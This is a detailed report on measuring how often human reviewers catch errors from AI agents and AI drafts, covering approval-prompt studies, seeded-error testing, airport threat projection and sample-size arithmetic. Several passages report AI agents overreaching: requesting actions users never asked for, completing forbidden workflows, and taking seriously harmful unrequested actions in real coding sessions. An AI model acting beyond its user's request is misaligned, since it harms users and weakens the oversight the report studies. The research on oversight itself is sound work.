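The detection rate was slightly lower in the group with the AI model, although the prevalence effect would suggest a higher one, because overreach made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% when people approved everything. Ten or eighteen prompts may be too few for people to learn how common overreach is, or they may have assumed that a request was reasonable if it had come through an automatic check.

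The remaining participants wrote their own rules in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions, or 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Yan did not assign some late recruits to this group at random, but the gap was just as clear among the people he had randomly assigned. All three groups felt about equally in control.

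Some approvals may not have been mistakes. When people approved each action separately, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would be glad of it. If that action were excluded, the group's detection rate would be 68%. The same uncertainty affects any study that counts doing more than the user requested as an error.

### What the approval screen shows

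How much a reviewer can see also affects her detection rate. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers each to judge 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set. The researchers designed four approval screens and showed each to 20 volunteers. In the table, d′ and the criterion, c, are calculated from the two refusal rates.

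| Approval screen | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

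With more information, people became better at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones, but they also became more willing to refuse requests of either kind. This greater willingness to refuse accounts for 20 to 22 points of the 31-point rise in detection, depending on which of the two changes one counts first. Perhaps the user's restriction, displayed above the request, reminded people that they could refuse.

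The gain from organising the facts is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people with the best screen approved 7.9 points fewer forbidden requests than those with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

An employer can't expect 76% detection if her staff see only a one-line description, and she may not get it with the better screen either. Reviewing 100 prompts a day at 33 seconds each takes 55 minutes, and a busy reviewer will probably spend less time. Hossain and colleagues also warn that professional reviewers, who rarely see a forbidden request, may behave differently from volunteers who saw one in half of their prompts.

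### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

The insurance reviewer's work is most like that of a doctor who edits AI-drafted replies to patients. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this task, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians each edited draft replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

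On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts. For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians left errors in, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

This result is striking because the physicians were experts, they had only 18 short messages to handle, and more than one draft in five was faulty, all of which should have helped them catch errors. But no real patients were at risk, and with only four faulty drafts, an easier error in one of them would have changed the average considerably.

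At work, doctors can avoid a draft's errors by ignoring it and writing their own reply, an option the simulation largely removed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of such drafts. If they missed errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts they used, and were as likely to use a faulty draft as a sound one, about 13% of all faulty drafts would reach patients, compared with the 67% that the simulation would suggest.

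Staff may leave a draft unused without having found anything wrong with it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that staff in other hospital trials also seldom used drafts, and almost always needed to edit them before sending. A doctor may shorten a long-winded reply but leave its one false statement in place.

Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were very common in these notes, and many were probably wrong words that made no sense in context. *For the record* warns that omissions may be harder to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

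### The detection rates side by side

| Study | What participants knew | Share of faulty items | Items per person | Stakes | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding agent | Someone was evaluating them, but not on what | One command per session | More than 50 prompts in some sessions | Paid; none of their own files | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | Some commands were threats | About 34% | About 10 per play | Game score | 66% |
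| Dissanayake and colleagues, before feedback | The checks covered only basic functions | One silent defect in three functions | 3 functions | Paid; no real product | 28% fixed |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, after feedback | Also how their earlier code had done | One silent defect in three functions | 3 functions | Paid; no real product | 51% fixed |
| Yan, approval of every action | It was a study of working with an AI assistant | 39% | 18 actions | $10; simulated day | 60% |
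| Yan, model review first | The same | 39% of actions, 70% of prompts | 18 actions, 10 prompts | $10; simulated day | 54% |
| Yan, own rules | The same | 39% | 18 actions, about 11 prompts | $10; simulated day | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain screen | They had to approve or deny an agent's requests | 50% | 12 requests | Unpaid; simulated | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | The same | 50% | 12 requests | Unpaid; simulated | 76% |
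| Biro and colleagues, doctors | They were editing AI drafts in a simulation | 22% | 18 drafts | No real patients | About 33% |

The lowest detection rate comes from the study with the rarest errors and the least informed participants. That fits the laboratory research on rarity and awareness, but the rest of the table follows this pattern less closely. People with the plain approval screen caught a smaller share of errors at 50% prevalence than Yan's participants did at 39%, and changing only the screen changed the detection rate by 31 percentage points. The kind of error and the information available can evidently matter as much as how common errors are.

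The rates also measure different tasks, since a tester only had to click "deny", whereas a programmer had to find the defect and repair it. Nobody in these studies could lose money, data or a patient by missing an error. None of the researchers measured the same people at work, so the table gives no direct estimate of how much each rate overstates or understates detection on the job.

### What users approve at work

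The field data come mainly from Anthropic. In March 2026, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

Like the 95% agreement among the Spanish police officers, these approval rates don't measure how many errors users catch. It is also hard to interpret the rise from 93% to 97%, which means refusals fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands they disliked. Many users also create rules that approve certain commands automatically, which changes the mix of prompts they still see. The two figures may also cover different kinds of users.

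The 39% for plans shows that users don't approve everything by reflex. Anthropic takes it as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands, which is plausible because plans come up less often and are written in ordinary language. But plans may also deserve rejection more often. A user who has described a task in one vague sentence may reject an error-free first plan because reading it reminds her of something she forgot to mention.

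Approval rates also leave out commands that run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. If dangerous commands are equally common in sessions with and without prompts, and users catch 13.6% of them when they see prompts, they catch at most about 10% overall.

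Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

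Unlike the experiments, the comparison comes from real work with real stakes. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands manually may have been working on riskier systems. The safety system may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. If it flags many auto mode sessions in which nothing bad happened, the percentage for auto mode will fall even if the mode is no safer. The figures also count only harmful actions that went ahead, not those that users stopped, so they don't measure either group's detection rate.

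## How can error detection be tested inside real work?

The figures that companies publish from ordinary use don't show how many errors people missed. An employer can find out by hiding its own errors, called seeded errors, among the items that staff normally review and counting how many they catch. The radiologists who read planted mammograms in their own clinic took a test of this kind. American airports have run such tests since the 1970s, according to *Covert Testing*, a web page by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The airports' experience also shows how a test inside real work can still overstate how many errors people catch.

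### Planting errors in the claims queue

Suppose the insurance company wants to know how many faulty drafts its reviewers catch. It could proceed like this:

1. Collect real failures. The company goes through complaints, appeals and past corrections, lists the mistakes its AI system has actually made, and plants each kind about as often as it occurs.
2. Have experts confirm them. Two experienced claims handlers separately read each altered draft with the files a reviewer would have. They should agree that the draft is wrong, that a reviewer could have found this out, and that nothing else is wrong with it.
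3. Insert them rarely. Someone outside the team adds the drafts to the normal queue at random times, perhaps one per hundred. The company also adds correct drafts that the same people have edited, to measure false alarms and to check that reviewers aren't just noticing the editing.
4. Block any harm. The software refuses to send a letter or payment based on a planted draft, and the company tries out this block before the test begins.
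5. Record what happens. The company logs the reviewer's decision, her reason, the time she took and how many other drafts were waiting.
6. Tell her afterwards which drafts the company planted, what was wrong with them and whether she caught it.

A list of past mistakes contains only those that somebody noticed. The subtlest errors are probably missing, so a detection rate measured against the list may be too high.

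With a coding agent, the employer could use the method from Anthropic's study and display a dangerous command in place of the real one. In real work, the user still has to read the original command and decide on it, so the software must then display it and ask again.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have automated most of these steps with threat image projection, the system used to produce the detection figures for baggage screeners cited earlier. The software usually adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the projected item, because the bag could also contain a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

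In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system projected threats onto 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that it monitored their performance.

As in the earlier airport study, the system didn't measure false alarms, so a screener could improve her score just by rejecting more bags. Some systems avoid this problem by showing complete images of prepared bags, some with threats and some without, among the real ones. The edited but correct drafts in step 3 serve the same purpose.

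Projected threats don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% had visual flaws or showed an unrealistic situation. For example, a bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray.

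These flaws had only a small effect on the measured miss rate. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), another 83 screeners searched the same images. They found threats at an odd angle about 6.5 percentage points more often, but such threats appeared in only about one image in six. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find than the rest.

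A more serious danger is that screeners learn to look for flaws in the image instead of threats. A claims handler who types a false sentence into an AI-written letter could create the same problem, because the sentence may not match the AI system's style. Having the system rewrite the letter to include the error would hide the edit better.

### What immediate feedback changes

Airports use projection to change screeners' behaviour as well as to measure it. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one. Projection makes threats appear more often and gives screeners regular feedback, which should keep them motivated. The resulting detection rate describes screeners who work with projection switched on. If the insurance company planted errors for a month and then stopped, its reviewers might start missing more errors again. Planting errors permanently avoids this problem, because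 reviewers then always work under the conditions in which they were measured.

Feedback can also make a screener careless when a threat may be real. If she flags a suspicious object and learns that the system didn't project it, she should take the object more seriously. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may conclude that the bag is safe. An insurance reviewer who flags a draft and learns that it wasn't a test might lose interest in it too. The company could avoid this by giving the results at the end of the week, though late feedback would probably motivate the reviewer less.

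Over the four years, the airport's screeners detected a growing share of projected threats. They may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have begun to recognise the pictures, since the airport's stated practice required replacing only about a tenth of them each year. The data can't separate the two explanations. An office with a small stock of planted drafts would have this problem much sooner, especially if reviewers discuss the drafts with each other.

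### Undercover tests with real objects

The same airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Staff found the item in 79% of the 1,184 undercover tests at X-ray positions. They detected projected threats more often, averaging about 90% by the later years. So even a test inside daily work can overstate how many real threats people would catch.

If odd angles reduced detection as little at this airport as in the 2025 study, they explain little of this gap. Familiar pictures may explain more, and so may the items that the airport's quality team chose for the undercover tests. The team graded each test by difficulty. In Buser and colleagues' statistical model, an average screener at one checkpoint would find a gun 82% of the time in the easiest tests, 61% in the middle group and 35% in the hardest. But the team graded the tests again after learning the results, and an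 item that somebody has just missed can easily seem harder than it was.

Projection was better at showing which screeners detect more threats. Screeners whose detection rate for projected threats was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of passing an undercover test. That corresponds to about an 85% chance of passing, compared with 79% for an average screener.

American undercover tests have produced far worse results. ABC News reported in 2015 that testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got weapons or explosives past screeners 95% of the time. The American and European results aren't directly comparable, because the testers had different aims. According to TSA, its own expert testers look for weaknesses, and when officers begin to catch a method, the testers move on to a harder one. This is a good way to improve security, but it gives a poor estimate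 of how many ordinary threats get through. The insurance company also has to choose between finding weaknesses and estimating how often reviewers miss ordinary errors. If it plants the hardest-to-spot errors its experts can think of, it will learn what reviewers can miss but not what share of everyday errors they do miss.

### When the test isn't secret

Undercover tests can also overstate how well screeners perform. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat tests that its local staff had carried out at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, according to *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness* (Grover, 2016), US Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. TSA suspected that local staff had trouble keeping their tests secret.

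GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) found that the problem had continued. The auditors compared about 15,600 tests, some run by local staff and others by headquarters staff using the same scenarios. At passenger checkpoints, screeners caught fewer items in the headquarters tests in each of three six-month periods, and the difference was larger than TSA's rules allowed. The actual rates are classified. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were close enough to meet the rules.

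The auditors watched some local tests and saw how screeners might guess that they were being tested. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said that officers often recognised a test because the testers always hid the items in the same bag.

Secrecy may not explain all of the difference. About 80 local teams built their own test items, partly from materials they bought themselves, and some of these items may have been easier to find. A claims office could likewise fail to keep its tests secret and make the planted errors too easy to find. Reviewers would soon recognize the planted drafts if they all had claim numbers from the same series, or if the team leader came by whenever one was in the queue.

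### Feedback that shifted the errors

Even if nobody recognises the planted items, they can change how people treat the other items. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants decided whether white blood cells were blasts, the abnormal cells from the earlier experiments. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

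Two thirds of the images represented the platform's real work, and participants got no feedback on these. Blasts made up 20% of them. The other third were test images with known answers. Participants learned the right answer after each test image, and only their results on test images decided who won the prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the test images for some participants and 50% for others.

| Share of blasts among test images | Blasts missed in the real work | Other cells wrongly flagged |
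|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 35% to 40% | About 10% to 15% |
| 50% | Fewer | More |

When 50% of the test images were blasts, the miss and false alarm rates were much closer together. People had become more willing to say "blast", rather than simply better at the task, although the share of blasts in the real work was the same.

Three things could have caused this, and the experiment changed all of them at once. Participants saw more blasts overall: if half of the images in one third of the set are blasts, and 20% of the rest are, then 30% of all the images are blasts. They also heard "blast" more often in the feedback. And because the prizes depended only on the test images, which were mixed in with the others, the best strategy was to judge every image as if it had a 50% chance of being a blast.

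For an employer, it matters little which one was responsible. If a company adds many errors to the queue and then reports how many its reviewers catch, the result is partly an effect of the test itself. The formula for the best criterion gives a rough idea of the size of that effect. Suppose a reviewer with a discriminability (d′) of 2 minimises her total mistakes, and 20 of the 1,000 drafts she checks are faulty.

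| Errors planted | Share of drafts that are faulty | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 17% |
| 10 | 3% | 23% |
| 250 | 22% | 64% |

Real people probably adjust in the same direction as this ideal reviewer, but much less. Planting ten errors distorts the result far less than planting 250, but the company takes much longer to collect enough data.

Epping and colleagues recommend two separate sets of test items. One matches the real prevalence and is used only to measure performance. The other is used for feedback and can contain more positives, so that people miss fewer of them. This is sensible, but the sets still affect each other when the same people see both. In the experiment, feedback on one set of images changed how people judged another set on which they got no feedback. A company that uses balanced feedback should therefore keep using it for as long as it relies on the measured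 rate.

### Checking again what people approved

Planted errors are never quite the same as natural ones. To study natural errors, a company can have an expert recheck a random sample of the drafts that reviewers approved. The reviewers didn't know which drafts would be rechecked, so the recheck can't have affected their work, at least the first time.

But the expert will miss some errors too, which makes the reviewers look better than they are. If reviewers catch a share d of all errors, and the expert finds a share e of those they missed, the detection rate will seem to be:

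d / [d + e(1 − d)]

Suppose reviewers catch 45% of errors. If the expert finds 80% of the errors they missed, their catch rate will appear to be 51%, or 62% if she finds only half. She may also read less critically if she knows that a colleague has approved every draft she is given, so it would help to mix in some that the colleague rejected.

Another method uses two people's independent reviews to estimate the total number of errors, including those neither person found. Suppose Anna finds 10 errors in a report and Ben finds 8, including 4 of Anna's. Ben found 40% of Anna's errors. If he also found 40% of all errors, the report contains 8/0.4, or 20. This estimate is too low if some errors are obvious and others aren't, because both people find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap large.

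Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, considered this method for a real software project but gave it up for the opposite reason. Their reviewers often found completely different defects, and the calculation gives no answer when there is no overlap. They thought it more accurate to follow the code through testing and into use and record every defect that turned up, but this takes years and still leaves some defects undiscovered.

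### Experiments in a live project

Porter and colleagues compared ways of reviewing code on a commercial product while its developers were building it. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned 88 pieces of code to reviews with one, two or four reviewers and one or two separate teams. Reviewers came mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

Random assignment made it possible to compare the methods without knowing how many defects the code contained, because each method should get about the same number on average. The methods didn't differ significantly in how many defects they found, though some took far longer. But if one method finds 10 defects per thousand lines and another finds 12, the experiment can't show whether the second method found 90% of the defects or 30%.

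The developers also knew about the experiment, and one of the researchers sat in on 125 of the 130 review meetings. They were therefore still subject to the effects of observation, even though they were working on a real product.

Every test on natural errors also has to separate true defects from reviewers' other remarks. In the project, only 18% of the issues reviewers raised at the meetings were true defects. Another 60% concerned style or readability, and 22% led to no change. A company that counted every remark as a caught error would greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

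### A whole shift in a simulator

A company can also have people work through a long simulated shift. The 83 screeners in the 2025 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues each examined 600 X-ray images in 60 to 90 minutes, with ten-minute breaks. The researchers knew which bags contained threats, so they could have measured false alarms as well as misses. Missed threats also put no aircraft at risk. However, a quarter of the bags contained a threat, far more than screeners see at work.

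A better simulation for the insurance reviewer would last a full day, with errors in 2% of drafts, ringing phones and a growing queue. If she handled 100 drafts, she would see only two errors, so collecting data this way would be expensive. She would also still know that no customer was waiting for her answer.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Covert seeding | Real workload and habits, with known errors | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
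| Expert recheck | Natural errors in undisturbed work | Errors that the expert also overlooks |
| Randomised experiment in a live project | Which way of reviewing finds more errors | The detection rate itself |
| Long simulated shift | Fatigue, workload and false alarms | Real consequences and months of experience with the system |

Seeding and rechecking work well together because they have different weaknesses. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors, but an expert's recheck finds so many missed errors that reviewers can't have caught more than 50% of the real ones, the planted errors were too easy.

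### Should reviewers know in advance?

An employer can ask staff for permission once, well ahead, since asking just before each planted draft would spoil the test. It tells them that planted drafts will appear at some point during the year, what it will record and who will see the results, and withholds only the timing.

This kind of general consent avoids most of the deception and gives reviewers a chance to object. If they discovered a secret programme by accident, they might stop trusting their managers and start treating every odd draft as a trick. Porter and colleagues had each developer sign a form confirming that they could withdraw at any time without trouble from the researchers or their own managers, and nobody withdrew. Consent means little without such a promise, because few people feel free to refuse their employer.

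Reviewers who know that errors are coming may read more carefully, in which case the company would overestimate how many errors they catch without such a programme. People who expect a test can still miss a lot. Baggage screeners who know about projection miss roughly one projected threat in ten, and the radiologists who had agreed to hidden cases missed 30% of the cancers. But neither study had a comparison group that didn't know about the test, so the people who knew may still have been more careful than usual.

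A company could use its own records to check whether announcing the programme makes reviewers more careful. Before the announcement, an expert rechecks drafts that reviewers approved in the previous months. A few months after it, she rechecks a new sample. If reviewers now catch many more natural errors, the announcement has probably made them more careful, provided that the AI system and the workload haven't changed.

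Letting people opt out can also distort the result. If the least careful reviewers are the most likely to refuse, the test will overstate how many errors the office catches. The company could still include everyone's work in an anonymous recheck, since routine quality control doesn't require planted errors.

### Using the results against staff

An American screener who fails an undercover test must immediately stop doing the tested task and complete extra training before resuming it, according to Grover. Anyone who detects too few projected threats in a month must complete the same training. European rules also require training for screeners with low scores, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results.

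One month of results is a weak basis for judging an individual. The average screener in the study by Buser and colleagues saw 345 projections in half a year, or about 58 a month. By their method, chance would account for roughly half of the variation in scores based on that many projections. They advise against using scores that unreliable for decisions about individuals. A claims office that plants ten errors a month among all its reviewers can learn something about how well the office as a whole catches errors after a year or two, but almost nothing about any one reviewer.

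Punishment also changes what the test measures. A reviewer who could lose her bonus over one missed error has every reason to flag anything doubtful, to warn her colleagues when she spots a planted draft, and to study what planted drafts look like. Her manager has reasons to be lenient about secrecy if his own evaluation depends on the score. (GAO did not accuse anyone at the airports of leaking tests on purpose.)

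*Simulating for real*, a paper about airport checkpoints, proposes "security drills" instead. These are also secret and take place during normal work, but their purpose is training, and officers can reflect on what happened without fearing the consequences. An insurance company could go further and report only the results for the whole office, but it then couldn't identify a reviewer who approves everything unread, which some employers won't accept. A compromise is to look more closely at a person's ordinary work after a low score, and to base any decision on that work rather than the score.

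### If a planted error escapes

TSA uses inert bombs in its undercover tests, and passengers never carry them. The local police learn about the test that morning, so that nobody draws a gun on a tester, but the people at the checkpoint don't know about it.

In the claims office, the main risk is that the software fails to stop a planted draft after a reviewer approves it. Suppose the company plants ten faulty drafts a month and reviewers approve 55% of them. If the software misses one in a hundred of those approved drafts, a planted error reaches a customer about every 18 months. If reviewers also approve 55% of genuine errors, 11 get through every month, as in the first example. But the company wrote the planted error on purpose, and a customer who loses a payment because of it would be right to be angrier.

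If a planted error gets past review, it does almost no harm when the customer is invented, because nobody will receive the letter. But invented customers also make the test easier to recognise, since a careful reviewer who looks one up in another system may find nothing. An error planted in a real customer's claim is more convincing but needs stronger safeguards. The company has to keep the correct draft ready and have someone review it promptly, just as the screener examines the bag again once the fictional bomb has gone.

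Even if the letter is blocked, a reviewer might phone the customer to explain a refusal that the company made up, or copy the false sentence into another file. For errors that could do serious damage within minutes, such as a wrong drug dose, a simulation is safer than any block.

Planted drafts can also end up in the AI system's training data. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may use people's approvals to train a model further, so poor oversight can affect the model itself. If a reviewer approves a planted error and the company later trains on approved drafts, it will teach the system the mistake it was testing for. The company should therefore mark every planted draft with a label reviewers can't see, and remove these drafts before anyone uses the records for training or statistics.

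## How many cases does a realistic study need, and how should its result be applied?

If the insurance company plants ten errors a month, it has 120 results after a year. If its reviewers catch half of them, their true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 41% to 59%. The company may find that range too wide to act on, so it should work out before it starts how many errors it needs to plant.

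### From margin of error to number of errors

Suppose reviewers catch each error with probability p, and the test contains n errors.

1. The share they catch varies by chance from one test to the next, with a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)/n].
2. In about 95% of tests, the result falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p. The margin of error, L, is therefore 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].
3. Solving for n gives n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/L².

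Testers in Anthropic's coding study caught about 14% of dangerous commands. Estimating a rate like that to within 5 percentage points requires about 185 errors (3.84 × 0.14 × 0.86 / 0.05²). If 1% of items are faulty, reviewers have to check about 18,500 items to encounter that many. Medical researchers also divide the number of cases needed by prevalence, using what *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* calls Buderer's formula.

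| Expected detection rate | Errors needed for ±10 points | Errors needed for ±5 points | Items for ±5 points if 20% are faulty | Items for ±5 points if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 46 | 185 | 925 | 18,500 |
| 50% | 96 | 384 | 1,920 | 38,400 |
| 75% | 72 | 288 | 1,440 | 28,800 |

Nobody knows the detection rate in advance, so it is safest to plan for 50%, which needs the most errors.

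A reviewer who handles 100 drafts a day would need 185 working days to review 18,500. An expert would also have to check every draft to establish which ones were faulty. Medical researchers sometimes find that a study of this kind can't be done. *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study* concludes that the UK has too few at-risk pregnancies for an ordinary study of a prenatal test for sickle cell disease.

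### Planting errors raises prevalence

Planted errors solve both problems, because the company can plant as many as it wants and knows where they are. But they make errors more common. The insurance office handles 12,000 drafts a year, of which 240 are faulty. If the company plants 185 errors over the year, the share of faulty drafts rises from 2% to 3.5%. If it plants them all in one month, the share that month rises to 17%, and the result may be a poor guide to a month in which 2% are faulty.

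The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a similar compromise when testing software that marks suspicious spots on medical images. In its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the agency acknowledges that a test in real clinics may be impractical when a disease is very rare, and allows "enriched" sets with extra abnormal cases. It also warns that readers may notice the enrichment and change how they read, an effect it calls context bias.

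*Impact of prevalence and case distribution in lab-based diagnostic imaging studies* (2019) compared five mammography studies, each with 20 radiologists, that differed in how common cancer was. As prevalence rose, the radiologists caught a larger share of the cancers and also recalled more healthy women, but their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. The chance that a radiologist rated a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case differed by at most 0.02 between prevalences. A study with an artificially high share of cancers can therefore give a fair estimate of this ability and still overstate the share of cancers that radiologists catch in practice.

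### Why 200 results can be worth 69

The sample-size formula assumes that all results are independent, but results from the same reviewer are correlated because careful reviewers tend to catch more errors than hasty ones. Let m be the number of errors each reviewer sees, and ρ the correlation between two results from the same reviewer.

1. Reviewers' own detection rates vary around the average, p, with variance ρp(1 − p).
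2. A reviewer's score on m errors varies because her own rate differs from the average and because of luck. The total variance is p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].
3. This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance of m independent results.

Suppose p is 50% and ρ is 0.1, so that reviewers' own rates typically differ from the average by about 16 percentage points. If 10 reviewers see 20 errors each, the company has 200 results, but these are worth only as much as 69 independent ones, because 200 must be divided by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. However many errors one reviewer sees, her results are never worth more than those of 10 reviewers who saw one error each, since the limit is 1/ρ.

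Using the same few errors for every participant causes a similar problem. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of programmers who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. The next table also assumes that detection rates for different errors typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points.

| How the company gets 200 results | Margin of error |
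|---|---|
| 200 reviewers, one error each, all different | ±7 points |
| 10 reviewers, 20 errors each, all different | ±12 points |
| 10 reviewers, all with the same 20 errors | ±16 points |
| 50 reviewers, all with the same 4 errors | ±26 points |

Researchers often use few reviewers. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, examined 51 studies in which several people read the same medical images. Half had six readers or fewer. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* quotes advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more. With four reviewers who differ as much as those in the example, the margin of error would be at least 15 points even if the company planted thousands of errors.

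Differences between reviewers add uncertainty when a researcher wants to know about reviewers in general. If an insurance company employs ten reviewers, tests them all and wants to know only how well those ten do, the differences between them add almost no uncertainty. But the company would have no basis for predicting how ten new recruits will do.

Anthropic's study had no repeated results, because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

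### Separating the causes

In the hidden-mammogram study, prevalence, setting and awareness all changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the 18-point gain. A factorial design avoids the problem by testing every combination of conditions. Suppose the insurance company varies how many drafts are faulty and whether reviewers know about planted errors, and gets these (invented) detection rates:

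| | Reviewers don't know | Reviewers know |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of drafts are faulty | 40% | 55% |
| 20% of drafts are faulty | 60% | 65% |

Knowing about the errors adds 15 points when errors are rare and 5 when they are common, an average of 10. Making errors common adds 20 points for reviewers who don't know about them and 10 for those who do, an average of 15. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of knowing, 5 − 15 = −10 points, which means each change adds less when the other is also made.

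A researcher who tested only the top-left and bottom-right cells would see a 25-point gain but couldn't explain it. One who started from the top-left cell and changed each condition separately would measure gains of 15 and 20 points and predict 75% with both changed, when the real figure is 65%.

Measuring an interaction takes more results than measuring an average effect. The average effect of knowing is the mean of two differences, while the interaction is one difference minus the other, so the interaction's margin of error is twice as large. With 200 independent results in each cell, the average effects have a margin of about 7 points and the interaction has one of about 14, so the company couldn't be sure that the −10 was real. Reducing the interaction's margin to 7 points would take 800 results per cell, which at 2% prevalence means 40,000 drafts in each of the two upper cells.

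Length and position in the session can be added to the same experiment. Two levels of all four conditions make 16 combinations, but every result counts towards all four comparisons, so the company doesn't need four times as many results to estimate the average effects. Each condition needs slightly different handling:

- Prevalence has to stay the same for a long block of drafts, because people adjust to it slowly.
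- For length, the company can put the same error into a short letter and a long summary and show them to different reviewers. Otherwise the long documents may simply contain harder errors.
- Position should be random within a session of fixed length, so that fast workers aren't the only ones who meet late errors.
- Awareness has to differ between people. A reviewer who knows about planted errors can't forget them for the second half of the study.

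*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* used a small factorial design of this kind. It had six combinations, with three different error counts and the errors placed in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

Order matters whenever one person works under several conditions. If every reviewer does the long documents last, the company can't separate the effect of length from the effect of tiredness. The FDA recommends randomising readers, cases and conditions, and suggests a Latin square as one method. With four conditions, a quarter of the reviewers work in each of the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that each condition comes first, second, third and last equally often. If people see the same cases twice, the FDA advises waiting at least four weeks between viewings. In a third of the studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues examined, the order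 of the imaging tests didn't change between readings.

Researchers disagree about whether to tell participants how common errors are. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists not knowing the prevalence as a feature of good design. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the researchers told readers that about half of the cases were malignant, because they thought undisclosed enrichment could distort readers' thresholds. Telling them is reasonable if the aim is to compare two tools under the same conditions, but it is a poor choice for estimating detection at work, because it probably makes readers more willing to flag cases.

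### Applying the result to a workplace

A study's average detection rate depends on its mix of conditions. If the workplace has a different mix, an employer can take the rate for each condition and weight it by the share of workplace errors that occur under that condition:

expected detection rate = sum of (share of workplace errors × detection rate in the study)

In Anthropic's study, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If 30% of decisions at a software company come early and 70% come late, the expected block rate is 0.30 × 17% + 0.70 × 5%, or 8.6%, well below the study's overall 13.6%.

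This calculation depends on several assumptions.

- Dangerous commands are equally common early and late. If they are twice as common late, 82% of them come late and the expected rate drops to 7.1%.
- Every decision belongs to one of the two groups. Prompts between "early" and the fiftieth would need a rate of their own.
- The length of the session causes the decline. If hasty testers simply reached 50 prompts more often, the company should weight by how many of its programmers are hasty.
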